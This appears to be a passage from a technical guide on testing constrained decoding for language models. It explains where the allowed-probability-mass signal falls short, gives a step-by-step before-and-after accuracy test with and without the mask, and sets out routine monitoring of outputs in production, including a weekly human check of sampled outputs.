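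Allowed mass can reveal only failures that also disturb the form of the output, so it is not enough on its own. Without a mask, 99.8% of Llama 3 8B's outputs on the eight-name task parsed, but only 15.5% of the answers were correct. The allowed mass for the format would presumably have stayed close to 1 despite the wrong answers.

A low allowed mass can also be a false alarm. For example, a new model version may tend to begin with a code fence, which makes the allowed mass very low at the first token but does not harm the answer. Recording the allowed mass separately for each field makes such cases easy to recognize. A low value inside the answer field deserves more attention than one at the opening brace, because it may mean that the rule does not allow something the new inputs need.

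### A measurement procedure

A test for a particular change can go as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred inputs from before the change and as many from after it, with known correct answers. With 400 in each group and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so a fall of less than about six points could be chance.
2. Run both groups with and without the mask. Keep the prompt, temperature, token budget and time limit the same, and make sure that the prompt describes the format the mask enforces.
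3. For each output, record whether it finished, whether it is valid, whether it is correct, and the product of its allowed masses.
4. Calculate accuracy over all inputs, counting outputs that time out or reach the token limit as wrong. Then calculate it among valid outputs alone. If the second figure is much higher, check whether the invalid outputs come mainly from harder inputs, as they did in the parsing test of 2019.
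5. Repeat the test with at least five wordings of the prompt, and report the worst one as well as the average. Under random sampling, also run each wording several times, to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs.
6. Compare how accuracy changed with and without the mask.

The last comparison narrows down the cause:

| Accuracy without the mask | Accuracy with the mask | Likely cause |
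|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls about as much | The model finds the new inputs harder |
| Falls | Stays about the same | The model breaks the format more often, and the mask repairs it |
| Stays about the same | Falls | The rule blocks good answers, conflicts with the prompt, or keeps outputs from finishing |

Once the system is in use, correct answers are usually not available for every input, but a program can still track the allowed mass, the share of outputs that hit a limit, and the average output length, and alert someone when any of these changes. A person should also check a random sample of outputs regularly, even when none of these figures has changed. Fifty outputs a week are enough to notice a fall in accuracy from 87.5% to 48%, or about 24 correct answers instead of 44. A fall of five points would take several months of such samples to detect.
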